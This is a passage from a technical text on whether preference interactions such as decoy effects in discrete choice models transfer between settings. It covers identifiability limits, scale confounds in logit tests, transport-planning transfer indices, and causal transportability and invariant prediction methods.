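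The data can reveal D's effect on A relative to B, which is the log odds of A to B with D present minus the log odds without D. It is 0.5 in both versions of the example. Zhang and colleagues calculate it by evaluating a fitted network on the relevant sets. A comparison of interactions between two settings should use these relative effects, because two models that make identical predictions can have different separate terms.

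Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size never determine the CDM, so measuring a relative effect requires sets of different sizes. Suppose people choose a, b and c 80%, 10% and 10% of the time when offered all three. Under IIA, a would beat b 89% of the time in a direct choice. The CDM can fit the same three shares with a beating b at any rate, even 11%. For ten options, choices from all 45 pairs and all 120 sets of three are enough to determine the CDM, whereas determining the universal logit requires choices from all 1,013 sets of two or more options.

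Data that consist only of choices between pairs are especially limiting. In a choice between A and D, the CDM uses only the difference between D's effect on A and A's effect on D. Adding 1 to both effects leaves every prediction about pairs unchanged, but it multiplies the odds of choosing A over B by about 2.7 when A, B and D are all available. An analyst cannot tell from pairs alone which version is right, however many they collect. Reward models are usually trained on pairs of answers, so their data have the same limitation.

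Software still returns an answer because analysts add a small penalty on large parameters, which determines which of the equally well-fitting versions it returns. Seshadri and colleagues derive a formula for that version. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and everyone obeys IIA, the full model fitted to pairs with a very small penalty predicts that adding any third option raises those odds to about 2.8 to 1. This interaction comes entirely from the penalty. The photo judgments have a related weakness because every set had three photos. The model predicted new judgments well, but its estimates of the separate effects depended partly on the penalty.

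A feature-based model can seem to escape the limit. Tomlinson and Benson report that one of their datasets on electoral districts determines the linear context logit, although it contains only pairs. The model's assumptions supply what the data lack. Suppose price is the only feature and an option with price x has utility (θ + a × average price) × x. Between two options with prices x and y, the difference in utility is

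θ(x − y) + (a/2)(x² − y²)

A model without interactions, in which each option's own utility is θx + (a/2)x², gives the same difference in utility between two options. The two models' predictions differ only when a third option changes the average price. An analyst who fits the interaction model to pairs is therefore assuming that the curve in the data comes from an interaction.

*Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that a test able to detect any violation of IIA needs a number of choices that grows at least as fast as the square root of the combined size of the sets it covers. With 30 options, that square root is about 127,000 if the test covers every possible set and about 30 if it covers only pairs. A researcher who can name the few sets that matter in the target therefore has a far easier problem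 than one who wants to rule out every interaction.

### Named options and new ones

The CDM has no learned parameters for an option missing from its training data, so it cannot predict how a new laptop will affect the old ones. Tomlinson and Benson note that label-based models in general have this limit. Their own model and the feature-based version of DeepHalo need only the new laptop's features.

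This works only if the features have the same meaning and units in both settings. Tomlinson and Benson rescale the features in their hotel, car and sushi data to have mean zero and standard deviation one. When they estimate how average price affects the weight of price, both prices are therefore measured in standard deviations. In a market where prices vary twice as much, the same effect in dollars would need a coefficient four times as large. An analyst who copied the old coefficient would conclude that the interaction had weakened when only the units had changed.

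Tomlinson and Benson could not compare interactions across their hotel, car and sushi data, because those datasets have different features. The 13 networks share the same six features, including a person's popularity and the number of contacts two people have in common. In five of the networks, including Facebook posts, text messages and a mathematics forum, common contacts mattered more when the people available to choose from were popular on average. Similar kinds of network also tended to have similar matrices of effects. This is some evidence that interactions recur across settings, but Tomlinson and Benson fitted each matrix separately and did not use one network's matrix to predict choices in another.

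## Statistical tests of whether an interaction is the same in two settings

Suppose a logit model fitted in the source gives A a main effect of 1.0 relative to B, and a decoy adds 0.5. In the target, the same model gives 0.5 and 0.25. Both estimates have halved, so people in the target may be choosing less consistently. If the target estimates are 1.0 and 0.25 instead, people choose between A and B as consistently as before, but the interaction has weakened. The interaction falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in both cases, so an analyst who looked only at the interaction could not distinguish them.

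| Setting | Main effect | Interaction | Share of A over B, no decoy | Share of A over B, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.0 | 0.5 | 73% | 82% |
| Target, noisier choices | 0.5 | 0.25 | 62% | 68% |
| Target, weaker interaction | 1.0 | 0.25 | 73% | 78% |

The confusion arises because we can estimate only the product of the weights and the scale parameter from choices. *Discrete choice models* (Davis, Burton and Kragt, 2016) explains that the scale is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the random part of utility, and that analysts usually set it to 1 in every dataset. Any difference in noise between datasets then changes the estimated coefficients. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels the scale. The interaction is half the main effect in the source and in the noisier target, but a quarter of it in the last row.

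A single ratio is weak evidence, because the main effect and the interaction could have halved for different reasons. If the model also has weights for price, size and battery life, and all of them have halved, a common change in noise is much more likely. A change of sign is easier to interpret because the scale is always positive, so extra noise can shrink an interaction but cannot reverse it.

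### The two-step test

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published the standard test for separating the two explanations, which compares log-likelihoods. A model's log-likelihood is the sum, over all choices, of the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the option the person chose, so a value closer to zero means a better fit.

In the first step, the analyst fits the model to the source and the target separately, which gives log-likelihoods L_S and L_T. The analyst then fits one set of coefficients to both datasets, but multiplies all the target's variables by a relative scale μ and picks the μ that fits best. If this joint model has log-likelihood L_μ, the test statistic is

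−2 [L_μ − (L_S + L_T)]

With K coefficients, the separate models have 2K parameters and the joint model has K + 1. If the coefficients are equal apart from scale, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom in large samples, and the analyst rejects equality when the statistic exceeds the critical value. If the first step does not reject equality, the analyst refits the joint model with μ fixed at 1. To test whether the scales are equal, the analyst compares twice the resulting drop in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. With enough data, the noisier target in the table would pass the first step and fail the second, while the target with the weaker interaction would fail the first.

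In *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017) applied the test to a survey of 230 people in Beijing about cars, taxis, public transport and shared vehicles. The name of each way of travelling appeared either as a column heading or in a row with the other attributes, and the method for generating the choice sets treated the name either as a fixed label or as one more attribute. This gave four formats with 690 choices each. The first step gave a statistic of 29.6 with 39 degrees of freedom, below the critical value of 54.6, so they did not reject equal coefficients. The second gave 12.4 with 3 degrees of freedom, above the critical value of 7.8, so they rejected equal scale. The scale was about a quarter lower in the two formats whose choice sets came from the method that treated names as attributes.

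The model had no interactions between ways of travelling, so the result concerns main effects. It is also weaker evidence of equality than it sounds. The travel-cost coefficient was −0.063 in one format and −0.032 in another, and the second is still about a third smaller in magnitude after adjusting for scale. The test failed to reject equality partly because estimates from 690 choices per format are imprecise.

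Davis and colleagues show that a test that lets scale differ between groups can miss a large difference in preferences. They simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing among three options with four attributes. One group cared about all four attributes. The other cared about only two and chose more erratically. When they forced the scales to be equal, the test rejected equal coefficients. When they let the scale differ, the test found almost no sign of a difference (a statistic of 0.02 with 3 degrees of freedom, p = 0.9995). If one of the ignored attributes had been the presence of a decoy, the test would have treated an interaction that existed in the source and was absent in the target as the same in both.

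Davis and colleagues found a more extreme case in real data. From a survey of 318 people about compensating for damage to marine wildlife, they separated out 68 who seemed to have answered at random. The test did not reject equal preferences in the two groups (p = 0.08), but only because the estimated scale of the random group shrank to about 0.00000002. Any set of preferences fits random answers if the scale is close enough to zero. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the coefficients multiplied by each group's own scale, with their uncertainty, so that readers can see whether they are distinguishable from zero.

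### Testing one interaction at a time

The two-step test covers all the coefficients together, so it is poor at detecting a change in only one. In a survey that Davis and colleagues analysed, 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations picked the most and least important reasons not to monitor their fishing grounds. One reason had a coefficient of 0.69 in the "most important" choices and −0.16 in the "least important" choices, after the model had reversed the sign of the latter to make the two comparable. The joint test still did not reject equality of the coefficients when the scale was allowed to differ between the two sets of choices (p = 0.27).

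Testing an interaction together with coefficients that have not changed can greatly reduce power. Suppose a test of the interaction alone would detect a change in it 80% of the time. Adding 19 unchanged coefficients to the test raises the critical value from 3.8 to 31.4 and lowers the chance of detection to about 30%.

Rossi and Bhat (2014), in *Guide for Travel Model Transfer*, describe how to test coefficients individually. The analyst pools the two datasets and adds a second copy of each variable, set to zero in the source data and left unchanged in the target data. The coefficient on the copy is the difference between the target and source coefficients, and its t-statistic tests whether that difference is zero. For a decoy, the extra variable would equal one when a decoy is present in the target data and zero otherwise.

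In a logit model, this method needs a correction for scale, because more noise in the target setting makes every coefficient differ between settings. The analyst can hold the main effects equal across settings, let the relative scale vary, and estimate a separate interaction for each setting. Comparing this model with one that also holds the interaction equal gives a test with one degree of freedom.

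Fox, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal transferability of models of mode-destination choice*, used the same arrangement for the effect of cost. Their data came from four surveys of the Toronto area between 1986 and 2006, each with 52,000 to 79,000 trips to work. They estimated the cost coefficients separately for each year, because these had clearly changed, and held the other coefficients equal across years. With the 1986 scale set to 1, the later scales were 0.88, 0.85 and 0.93.

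These estimates are accurate only if the other coefficients stayed the same. If the effects used to estimate the scale have themselves changed, the scale will be wrong, and so will the conclusion about the interaction. This assumption is especially doubtful when the goal changes. In the earlier example of the salad and the burger, a health goal doubled the weight on health and halved the weight on taste. If we assumed that the weight on health had stayed constant, we would conclude that choices had become more consistent and the scale had doubled, but if we assumed the same of taste, we would conclude that the scale had halved.

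### When equality fails but predictions are still usable

Transport planners often borrow a model from another city because a local survey is expensive, and they have developed their own measures of transfer. The transferability test statistic compares the source model with one fitted in the target, using the target's data for both:

TTS = −2 [L_T(β_S) − L_T(β_T)]

Here L_T(β_S) is the log-likelihood of the target's choices under the source coefficients, and L_T(β_T) is their log-likelihood under the target's own coefficients. If the source and target coefficients are equal, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coefficient. The test does not adjust for scale, so it can reject equality when the target's choices are noisier, even if every ratio of coefficients is unchanged.

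The transfer index measures how much of the local model's advantage the borrowed model keeps:

TI = [L_T(β_S) − L_T(ref)] / [L_T(β_T) − L_T(ref)]

The reference model is deliberately crude and often just predicts the target's overall shares. An index of 1 means the borrowed model fits as well as the local one, and a negative index means the borrowed model fits worse than the reference model.

The two measures often disagree. Frank Koppelman and Chester Wilmot, who devised the index, divided commuters to central Washington, D.C. into three groups by where they lived and used each group's model to predict how the others would travel. According to the National Academies' *Travel Demand Forecasting* (2012), they rejected equal coefficients for all three pairs of areas, yet the transferred models provided close to 80% of the information that local models did. Mamdoohi, Seyedabrishami and Baghestani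 (2014), in *Final analytical comparison of aggregate and disaggregate mode choice models transferability*, found the same disagreement when they transferred models between the Iranian cities of Qazvin and Shiraz. They rejected equality in both directions, but models of individual travellers had average indices of 0.65 and 0.68, while models fitted to the totals for each pair of districts had negative averages.

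Sample size explains much of the disagreement. If a model predicts that 50% will choose A and 52% do, the test statistic is 1.6 with 1,000 choices and 16 with 10,000. The critical value for one coefficient is 3.8, so the same two-point error is significant only in the larger sample. The transfer index would be about the same in both. Fox and colleagues found that most coefficients differed significantly between years even when they were similar in size, so they focused on the size of the differences.

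Whether a model is usable depends on what its predictions are for. Fox and colleagues' most detailed 1986 model had an index of 0.73 in 1996. It predicted that 75.4% of commuters would drive and 11.8% would take local public transport, but the actual shares were 73.3% and 14.7%. A road planner might accept the two-point error in driving, but a bus company might not accept a public transport forecast that was about a fifth too low.

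The index also depends on the direction of transfer. Koppelman and Wilmot pointed out that equality is symmetric, whereas a model may transfer well one way and badly the other. In one version of the Toronto models, the 1986 model had an index of 0.72 when applied to 2001, but the 2001 model had an index of 0.59 when applied to 1986.

These studies all measured the transfer of models in which no option changed the appeal of another. Even if a model included such an interaction, a high index would be poor evidence about it, because main effects usually account for most of the fit. Suppose half the target's choice sets in the table above have a decoy, and the target's true interaction is 0.25. The source model, with its interaction of 0.5, would still have an index of 0.98 in this target if the reference gives A and B even odds.

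The index measures the interaction if the reference has the correct main effect but no interaction. With this reference, the index falls to about 0.09, so carrying over the interaction is barely better than leaving it out. The carried-over value of 0.5 is as far from the true value of 0.25 as 0 is. As a rule of thumb, an interaction of the right sign is worth carrying over unchanged only if it is less than twice as large in the source as in the target.

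The usual corrections would not solve this problem. *Assessing the spatial transferability of mode choice models* applied models of travellers' use of shared electric vehicle hubs in Amsterdam to Manchester. Rescaling all the coefficients improved predictions for individuals, and updating each option's constant improved the predicted shares. Neither correction changes the size of an interaction relative to the weights on the attributes, so an interaction that was twice as large as it should be relative to those weights would remain so.

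### Degrees of sameness

Psychologists use a more graded idea of equality, developed for questionnaires. Before comparing anxiety scores from two countries, they check that the questions work the same way in both, a property called measurement invariance. In the usual model, a person's answer to a question is an intercept, plus a loading multiplied by the person's level of anxiety, plus an error. Configural invariance means that the same questions reflect the same trait in both countries. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so one more unit of anxiety changes an answer by the same amount in both. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, so equally anxious people give the same answers on average. Researchers add these conditions one at a time and check whether the model fits significantly worse after each.

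The same levels can be applied to an interaction by analogy. Write the log odds of choosing A over B as

log odds = α + βx + δD

where x is the difference in price, and D is 1 if the decoy is present and 0 if it isn't. The configural level means that the decoy affects the choice between A and B in both settings, though δ may differ in size and even in sign. At the metric level, δ and β are the same in both settings, apart from a common scale. At the scalar level, α is also the same.

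A developer carrying over the coefficient δ needs the metric level, whereas a shop using the whole source model to forecast sales needs the scalar level and an equal scale. Suppose δ is 0.5 in both settings and the prices are equal. If α is 0 in the source, the decoy raises A's share of the choices between A and B from 50% to 62%. If α is 2.2 in the target, where A was already the favourite, the decoy raises A's share only from 90% to 94%. The same interaction therefore adds 12 percentage points in the source but only 4 in the target. The shop can correct its forecast by estimating α again from a modest number of target choices made without a decoy.

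Psychologists also face a version of the scale problem. Anxiety has no natural unit, so they often define one by fixing the loading of a single question at 1. If that question is the one that works differently in the second country, the loadings of the other questions will seem to have changed instead.

The example with α shows that two interactions can be equal in log odds and unequal in percentage points. The reverse can also happen. If a decoy raises A's share from 50% to 60% in the source and from 80% to 90% in the target, the effect is 10 points in both, but in log odds it is 0.41 in the source and 0.81 in the target.

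An interaction can vanish when the units change. Suppose people choose A over B by 2 to 1, and a new option takes 30% of all choices in line with independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A falls from 67% to 47% and B from 33% to 23%. A loses twice as many percentage points as B, but the log odds of choosing A over B don't change, because the odds are still 2 to 1. Analysts therefore need to choose the units before they look at the results. Log odds suit a question about the mechanism in a logit model, and percentage points suit a question about how many people will choose differently. If the decoy raises A's share of the choices between A and B in one setting and lowers it in the other, the effect reverses sign in either unit.

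### What a rejection of IIA can show

Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published the best-known test for a preference interaction in 1984, but positive results in both settings would not show that the interaction transfers.

The analyst fits a logit model to everyone's choices from the full set. Then the analyst removes one option, drops the people who chose it, and fits the model again to the rest. If IIA holds, the two sets of coefficients should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

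H = (b_R − b_F)′ (V_R − V_F)⁻¹ (b_R − b_F)

where b_F and b_R are the coefficients from the full and restricted fits, and V_F and V_R measure their uncertainty. A large H, judged against a chi-squared distribution, is evidence against IIA. In small samples, V_R − V_F may not behave like a proper variance, and H can even come out negative.

Rejecting IIA does not identify the cause of the violation, which could be a decoy, a similar rival, or a mix of people with different fixed tastes, like the commuters who never take a bus. Rejecting it in both settings does not show that the interaction transfers, because IIA also fails in both if a decoy helps A in the source and hurts it in the target.

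The test can also miss a decoy's effect entirely. In the first section's example, 59% chose A, 36% chose B and 5% chose the decoy. Dropping the 5% leaves the odds of A to B unchanged. If the model has only a constant for each option, the two fits therefore agree, even though the decoy has added 0.5 to A's utility. Everyone who chose A or B still saw the decoy, so measuring its effect requires data from people who chose without it.

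### A break that the average hides

Developers more often check a model's overall accuracy in the target than run any of these tests. Suppose a model predicts 80% of choices correctly in the source, and 10% of the choice sets contain a decoy. In the target, accuracy stays at 80% on the sets without a decoy but falls to 40% on the sets with one. Overall accuracy is then

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

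The model is now wrong more often than right on the sets with a decoy, but overall accuracy falls by only four points, which looks like an ordinary decline. If the target's other choices happen to be slightly easier and accuracy on them rises to 84.4%, overall accuracy stays at 80% and there is no fall to investigate.

Even the four-point fall from 80% to 76% could be due to chance, since it is only about 1.5 standard errors with 500 test choices in each setting. The 50 decoy sets within each 500 are far more informative, because accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%, or about 4.5 standard errors. An evaluator who reports accuracy separately for sets with a decoy can therefore detect the change without collecting more data.

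Separate figures still do not identify the cause, because the products in the decoy sets may have changed in their own appeal.

### The direct test

To isolate the interaction, a researcher can offer the same A and B in four conditions, with and without the decoy in both the source and the target. The researcher should randomly assign who sees the decoy. Otherwise the people who see it may differ from those who don't, as in the pet shop example, where people who preferred dogs were more likely to be offered a fish.

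In each of the four cells, the researcher counts the people who chose A and those who chose B and takes the log odds. The change in the interaction is the decoy's effect in the target minus its effect in the source:

change = (target with decoy − target without) − (source with decoy − source without)

Any difference in how much people like A and B themselves cancels out, because it shifts the log odds in both of the target's cells by the same amount.

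The required sample size depends on the uncertainty of the log odds. If a cell has n independent choices between A and B, and a proportion p are for A, the variance of the log odds is approximately 1 / [n p (1 − p)]. At even odds, p(1 − p) is one quarter, so the variance is 4/n. Variances add when independent estimates are added or subtracted, so a combination of four has a variance of 16/n and a standard error of 4/√n.

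For significance at the 5% level, the estimated change must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To exceed that threshold in 80% of experiments, the true change must be a further 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in all. For a true change of 0.5,

2.80 × 4/√n = 0.5, so √n = 22.4 and n ≈ 502

The researcher therefore needs about 500 choices of A or B in each of the four cells, or 2,000 in total. Detecting an interaction of 0.5 in a single setting takes about 250 choices in each of two cells, or 500 in total, so comparing two settings takes four times as many.

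Several things raise the number:

- People who choose the decoy don't count. If 6% do, the cells with a decoy need about 535 people each.
- Lopsided choices carry less information. If 90% choose A in every cell, each cell needs about 1,400 choices.
- Halving the change to be detected, from 0.5 to 0.25, quadruples the number to about 2,000 per cell.
- Repeated choices by one person are not independent. If each person makes ten choices in the same cell and the correlation between them is 0.1, each cell needs about 950.

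When people in both settings choose A and B about equally often without the decoy, the four cells are not enough to distinguish a weaker interaction from more erratic choice. More erratic choice reduces the scale of the log odds, but log odds near zero stay near zero whatever the scale. If the decoy's effect falls from 0.5 to 0.25, either explanation is therefore possible. The researcher can add a comparison without a decoy in which most people prefer one option, such as A against a more expensive version of B. If 73% choose A in the source, the log odds are 1.0, and 500 choices are enough to estimate them to within about 0.2. A fall to 0.5 in the target would suggest that the scale had halved, provided that people there care about price as much as in the source.

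Testing for a reversal doesn't require such a yardstick. If the decoy adds 0.5 in the source setting and subtracts 0.5 in the target setting, about 340 choices per cell give an 80% chance of finding a significant effect of the right sign in both.

A nonsignificant difference between settings does not show that the interaction has transferred. With 500 choices per cell, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.35 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would still be compatible with an interaction of 0.5 having shrunk by more than two-thirds. To claim that the interaction is the same, the researcher should state in advance how large a difference would be harmless, and then show that the true difference is smaller. If that margin is 0.25 and the interaction has not changed at all, the usual equivalence test at the 5% level requires about 2,200 choices per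 cell for 80% power.

Even a precise comparison covers only the two settings compared. A forecast interval for the error in a third setting requires data from many settings. The source data can still be useful when the interaction differs significantly between the two settings. If only the mix of buyers has changed, Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula may still give the right value for the target.

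## When causal assumptions justify carrying an interaction to a new setting

In the earlier example of first-time and experienced buyers, an analyst could calculate a decoy's effect in the target without running an experiment there. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such calculations are valid. They call an effect transportable if experiments in the source and observations of the target are enough to determine its value there.

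For a preference interaction, the intervention is adding an option to the choice set. In Pearl's notation, do(D = 1) means a researcher shows the decoy to everyone, whatever set they would otherwise have seen, and do(D = 0) means the researcher shows it to nobody. The decoy's causal effect is the difference in A's share between the two. As in the pet shop example, comparing people who happened to see the decoy with people who didn't may give a different answer.

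### Marking where two settings differ

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In a simple diagram of a shop, the decoy and the buyer's experience each have an arrow to the buyer's choice. A selection diagram adds selection nodes, each pointing to a variable whose mechanism, the process that sets its value, may differ between source and target. A selection node pointing to experience means the two shops may attract different mixes of novices and experts. One pointing to the choice means buyers with the same experience may choose differently in the two shops.

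The analyst makes an assumption wherever a selection node is missing. If no selection node points to the choice, the analyst is assuming that novices respond to the decoy the same way in both shops, and that experts do too. If every variable has a selection node pointing to it, the shops may have no mechanism in common, and the source experiment provides no information about the target.

The standard theory also assumes that both settings have the same variables, the same causal arrows between them and the same meaning for the intervention, as *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) explains. That is reasonable for two laptop shops, but for a laptop shop and a hotel website, the analyst must first decide what counts as the same decoy.

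### Reweighting by the target's buyers

Suppose a decoy raises A's share by 16 percentage points among novices and doesn't affect experts. Nobody picks the decoy. Novices make up 75% of buyers in the source and 25% in the target.

| A's share | Novices | Experts | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the decoy | 50% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| With the decoy | 66% | 90% | 72% | 84% |
| Effect in points | 16 | 0 | 12 | 4 |

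An analyst who has run the experiment only in the source can fill in the target column with the transport formula:

P\*(A | do(D)) = Σ P(A | do(D), z) × P\*(z)

The asterisk marks the target, z is the buyer's experience, and the sum runs over novices and experts. With the decoy, this gives 0.25 × 66% + 0.75 × 90% = 84%. Without it, the result is 80%, so the decoy's effect is 4 percentage points. The analyst needs to learn only the share of novices in the target.

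Some definitions of external validity require a result to hold in the new setting without adjustment. By that standard, the 12-point effect is not externally valid in the target, even though we can calculate the target's effect exactly from the source experiment and the share of novices.

The estimate can still be imprecise. If 1,000 source buyers saw the decoy and 1,000 didn't, only 250 in each group were experts, but experts make up three-quarters of the target. The 95% margin of error for the target is about 4 points, as large as the effect. If the source had no experts, the analyst would have no expert data to reweight.

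The formula averages shares, and averaging log odds instead gives the wrong answer. The decoy adds 0.66 to the novices' log odds of choosing A over B. A quarter of that is 0.17, but the log odds in the target as a whole rise by 0.27.

Choosing the wrong groups is a more serious mistake. Suppose the source shop records the age of each customer's account but not their experience, and all its novices have new accounts while all its experts have old ones. The target shop opened last week, so every account is new. Reweighting by account age predicts an effect of 16 points, although the true effect is still 4. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skills as a stand-in for age. Skills may differ between two cities because the residents' ages differ, which calls for reweighting, or because people of the same age have different skills, which doesn't. When nobody has measured age,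 the data look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to learn the reason from another source.

### A new goal that changes the response

Now suppose the target's buyers have a different goal that changes how novices respond to the decoy. The diagram then needs a selection node pointing to the choice. An analyst can prove that an effect is not transportable by describing two possible targets that match on everything the analyst can observe but have different effects.

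In both targets, 25% of buyers are novices, half of the novices choose A without the decoy, and experts ignore the decoy. The shop has not yet shown the decoy to anyone. The decoy would raise the novices' share of A to 60% in one target and lower it to 40% in the other, so the effect on the whole shop would be +2.5 points in the first and −2.5 in the second. The source experiment is the same in both cases, so the analyst can't use it to determine which target is the real one. Reweighting could never produce the negative effect, because any weighted average of 16 and 0 lies between them.

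The analyst needs choices made under the new goal. If experts still ignore the decoy, an experiment on novices is enough. With about 770 novices in each of two conditions, the analyst could estimate their response to within 5 percentage points and the effect on the whole shop to within 1.25 points.

One alternative is to assume that the goal changes how much people like A but not the size of the interaction. Pearl and Bareinboim note that such assumptions, for instance that certain effects add up, allow transfers that their general method does not. The choice of unit affects the prediction here too. If 80% of the target's novices choose A without the decoy, adding 16 points raises their share to 96%, adding 0.66 to the log odds raises it to 89%, and multiplying the share by 1.32 takes it above 100%. Medical researchers sometimes assume a constant ratio. *Transportability methods for failure-time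 outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) uses ratios of risks to extend a trial of lung cancer screening to the wider US population.

A difference between settings may also affect only a step before the choice. Suppose 80% of the source's novices notice that the decoy is worse than A. Of those who notice, 70% choose A, compared with 50% of those who don't, which gives the 66% in the table. The target's page layout makes the comparison harder, so only 40% notice. If noticing has the same effect on choice in both shops, the novices' share of A with the decoy is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%, and the decoy's effect on them is 8 points. The analyst needs data from the target only on what people notice. The calculation fails if novices who notice also tend to like A more for some other reason.

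### Shops that compose their menus differently

Two shops may have the same buyers but differ in how their software decides who sees the decoy. The selection node then points to the decoy. Pearl and Bareinboim prove that the analyst can ignore this node if the source shop ran a randomised experiment, because randomisation removes any link between a buyer's tastes and the set they see.

With ordinary sales records, the analyst has to account for expertise. Suppose the source shop's software shows the decoy to 80% of novices and 20% of experts. Among buyers who saw the decoy, 68% chose A. Among those who didn't, 73% did, because most of them were experts, who like A. The decoy seems to reduce A's share by 5 points, although it actually adds 12. If the target shop shows the decoy to everyone, a model trained on these records will predict a change in the wrong direction. Comparing novices with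 novices and experts with experts gives the decoy's actual effect on each group.

When there are too many kinds of buyer to compare one by one, Tomlinson and colleagues treat the whole choice set as the treatment. They weight each recorded choice by one divided by the probability that a person with the chooser's recorded characteristics would see that set. An expert who saw the decoy would count five times, and a novice who saw it 1.25 times. This works only if the recorded characteristics account for the link between people's tastes and the sets they see, and if every kind of person has some chance of seeing each set. Tomlinson and colleagues consider the first condition reasonable when a recommender system builds the sets from facts the analyst also has. They doubt it holds when shoppers build their own sets by clicking around a site, since facts such as age and gender explain little of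 that behaviour.

The decoy's effect can also depend on the other products on the page. If the decoy works better on short menus than on long ones, the analyst can treat menu length like experience and reweight by the target's mix of short and long menus. Reweighting is not enough if shoppers also draw conclusions about the market from the menu. How the shop composes its menus then affects how people respond to the decoy, so a selection node must point to the choice as well.

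### Autonomous relations in economics

Economists faced this problem long before selection diagrams existed. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) traces the question of how a model will perform in a new domain back at least to Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Haavelmo imagined someone testing a car on a flat, dry road and measuring how its top speed depends on the pressure on the accelerator. The resulting formula could be very accurate, but it might fail as soon as any working part of the car changed, while the laws of friction would still hold. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it continues to hold when other parts of the system change.

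A relation that combines several others usually has less autonomy than any of them. The decoy's 12-point effect, for example, combines the novices' response, the experts' response and the mix of buyers, so a change in any of the three can alter it. The novices' 16-point response depends on fewer things, but it still depends on noticing, so it also combines several relations. Haavelmo accepted that one could always look for something more basic. He described finding autonomous relations as an art that needs intuition and factual knowledge.

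According to a discussion recorded in *Semaine d'étude sur le role de l'analyse econometrique*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans called a relation autonomous if one could take it out of one model and insert it in another. This is close to what developers do with learned interactions.

In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that people base their decisions partly on what they expect from the government, so a new policy can change the behaviour that economists used to predict its effects. The standard example is the link between low unemployment and high inflation, which became a less reliable guide once governments tried to exploit it. Something similar could happen if a shop found that a decoy worked in an experiment and then put one on every page. Shoppers who caught on would ignore the decoys, so the new policy would shrink the effect. Lucas's followers therefore look for structural parameters, such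 as tastes, that they expect to stay the same when policy changes.

Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) reports that Rudebusch found the critique of modest importance for monetary policy models, while Lindé argued that a standard test could not detect the problem in small samples.

### Looking for relations that hold in several settings

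An analyst with data from several settings can try to find the stable relations instead of assuming them. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that a model that includes all the direct causes of an outcome should fit equally well in every setting, as long as nothing interferes with the mechanism that produces the outcome. The paper's method tests whether each possible set of predictors has the same relation to the outcome in all the settings, then keeps only the predictors that appear in every set that passes.

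Suppose three shops show the decoy at random to 20%, 50% and 80% of buyers, and 74%, 75% and 76% of their buyers are novices. The candidate predictors are the decoy and experience.

- With no predictors, the model fails, because A's overall share rises from about 63% in the first shop to 69% in the third.
- Experience alone also fails, because novices choose A more often in shops that show the decoy more.
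- The decoy alone passes in samples of ordinary size, because its effect is close to 12 points in all three shops.
- The decoy and experience together pass, if the model lets the decoy's effect depend on experience.

Only the decoy appears in both of the sets that pass, so the method correctly names it as a cause but leaves out experience. At the usual 5% level, the method has at least a 95% chance of naming no false causes, provided its assumptions hold. But it can miss true ones, and an analyst who assumed the 12-point effect was stable would be wrong about a shop where 25% of buyers are novices. Adding such a shop to the data solves the problem, because the model with the decoy alone then fails.

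Peters and colleagues show that the method finds more causes when there are more settings and they differ more, and that it finds none when there is only one setting. As Haavelmo had pointed out, a factor that could strongly influence an outcome can show no influence in the data because it never varied. If every shop in the data serves buyers with the same goal, the method cannot reveal that a new goal would reverse the decoy's effect. If the goals vary but nobody recorded them, the decoy's effect will differ between shops for reasons the data don't show. With enough data, the method will then reject every set of predictors, so the analyst can at least see that something is wrong.

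The usual version of the method also assumes that no unmeasured variable affects both the predictors and the outcome. This assumption would often fail in shops whose software chooses sets to suit each buyer's tastes.

### The diagram has to come from somewhere

The main objection to transportability theory is that the analyst has to know how the two settings differ. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that determines, for any selection diagram, whether the effect is transportable. But the analyst has to supply the diagram, and if the diagram is wrong, the answer may be wrong too.

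Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method needs this knowledge, but argue that nobody can justify a transfer without it. An analyst who copies the 12-point effect to a new shop assumes that no relevant mechanism differs. A developer who trains a pairwise preference model on paid annotators and uses it for customers assumes that customers compare answers the same way annotators do. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Drawing the diagram makes these assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them.

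The reply is right about what a transfer requires, but it doesn't make the assumptions any more likely to be true. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) checked the assumption behind ordinary reweighting, that people with the same recorded characteristics respond alike everywhere. They used 680 studies from 65 sites, in which laboratories had repeated the same 25 experiments on topics such as moral judgment and the framing of gains and losses. For each pair of sites, they predicted one site's result from the other's, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result much less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than unadjusted intervals did. None of the experiments involved decoys, but the laboratories followed the same instructions, so their settings probably differed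 less than a typical source and target do.

More encouragingly, Jin and colleagues found that the part of the difference that reweighting couldn't explain was usually no larger than the difference in recorded characteristics, when both were measured in standard deviations. An analyst could use this pattern to set a margin of error, but for a decoy the margin would be very wide. If a random half of the source's buyers saw the decoy, one standard deviation on their measure is about 160 percentage points, because individual choices vary so much. Even if the target had 71% novices instead of 75%, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, the margin would be about 16 points in either direction.

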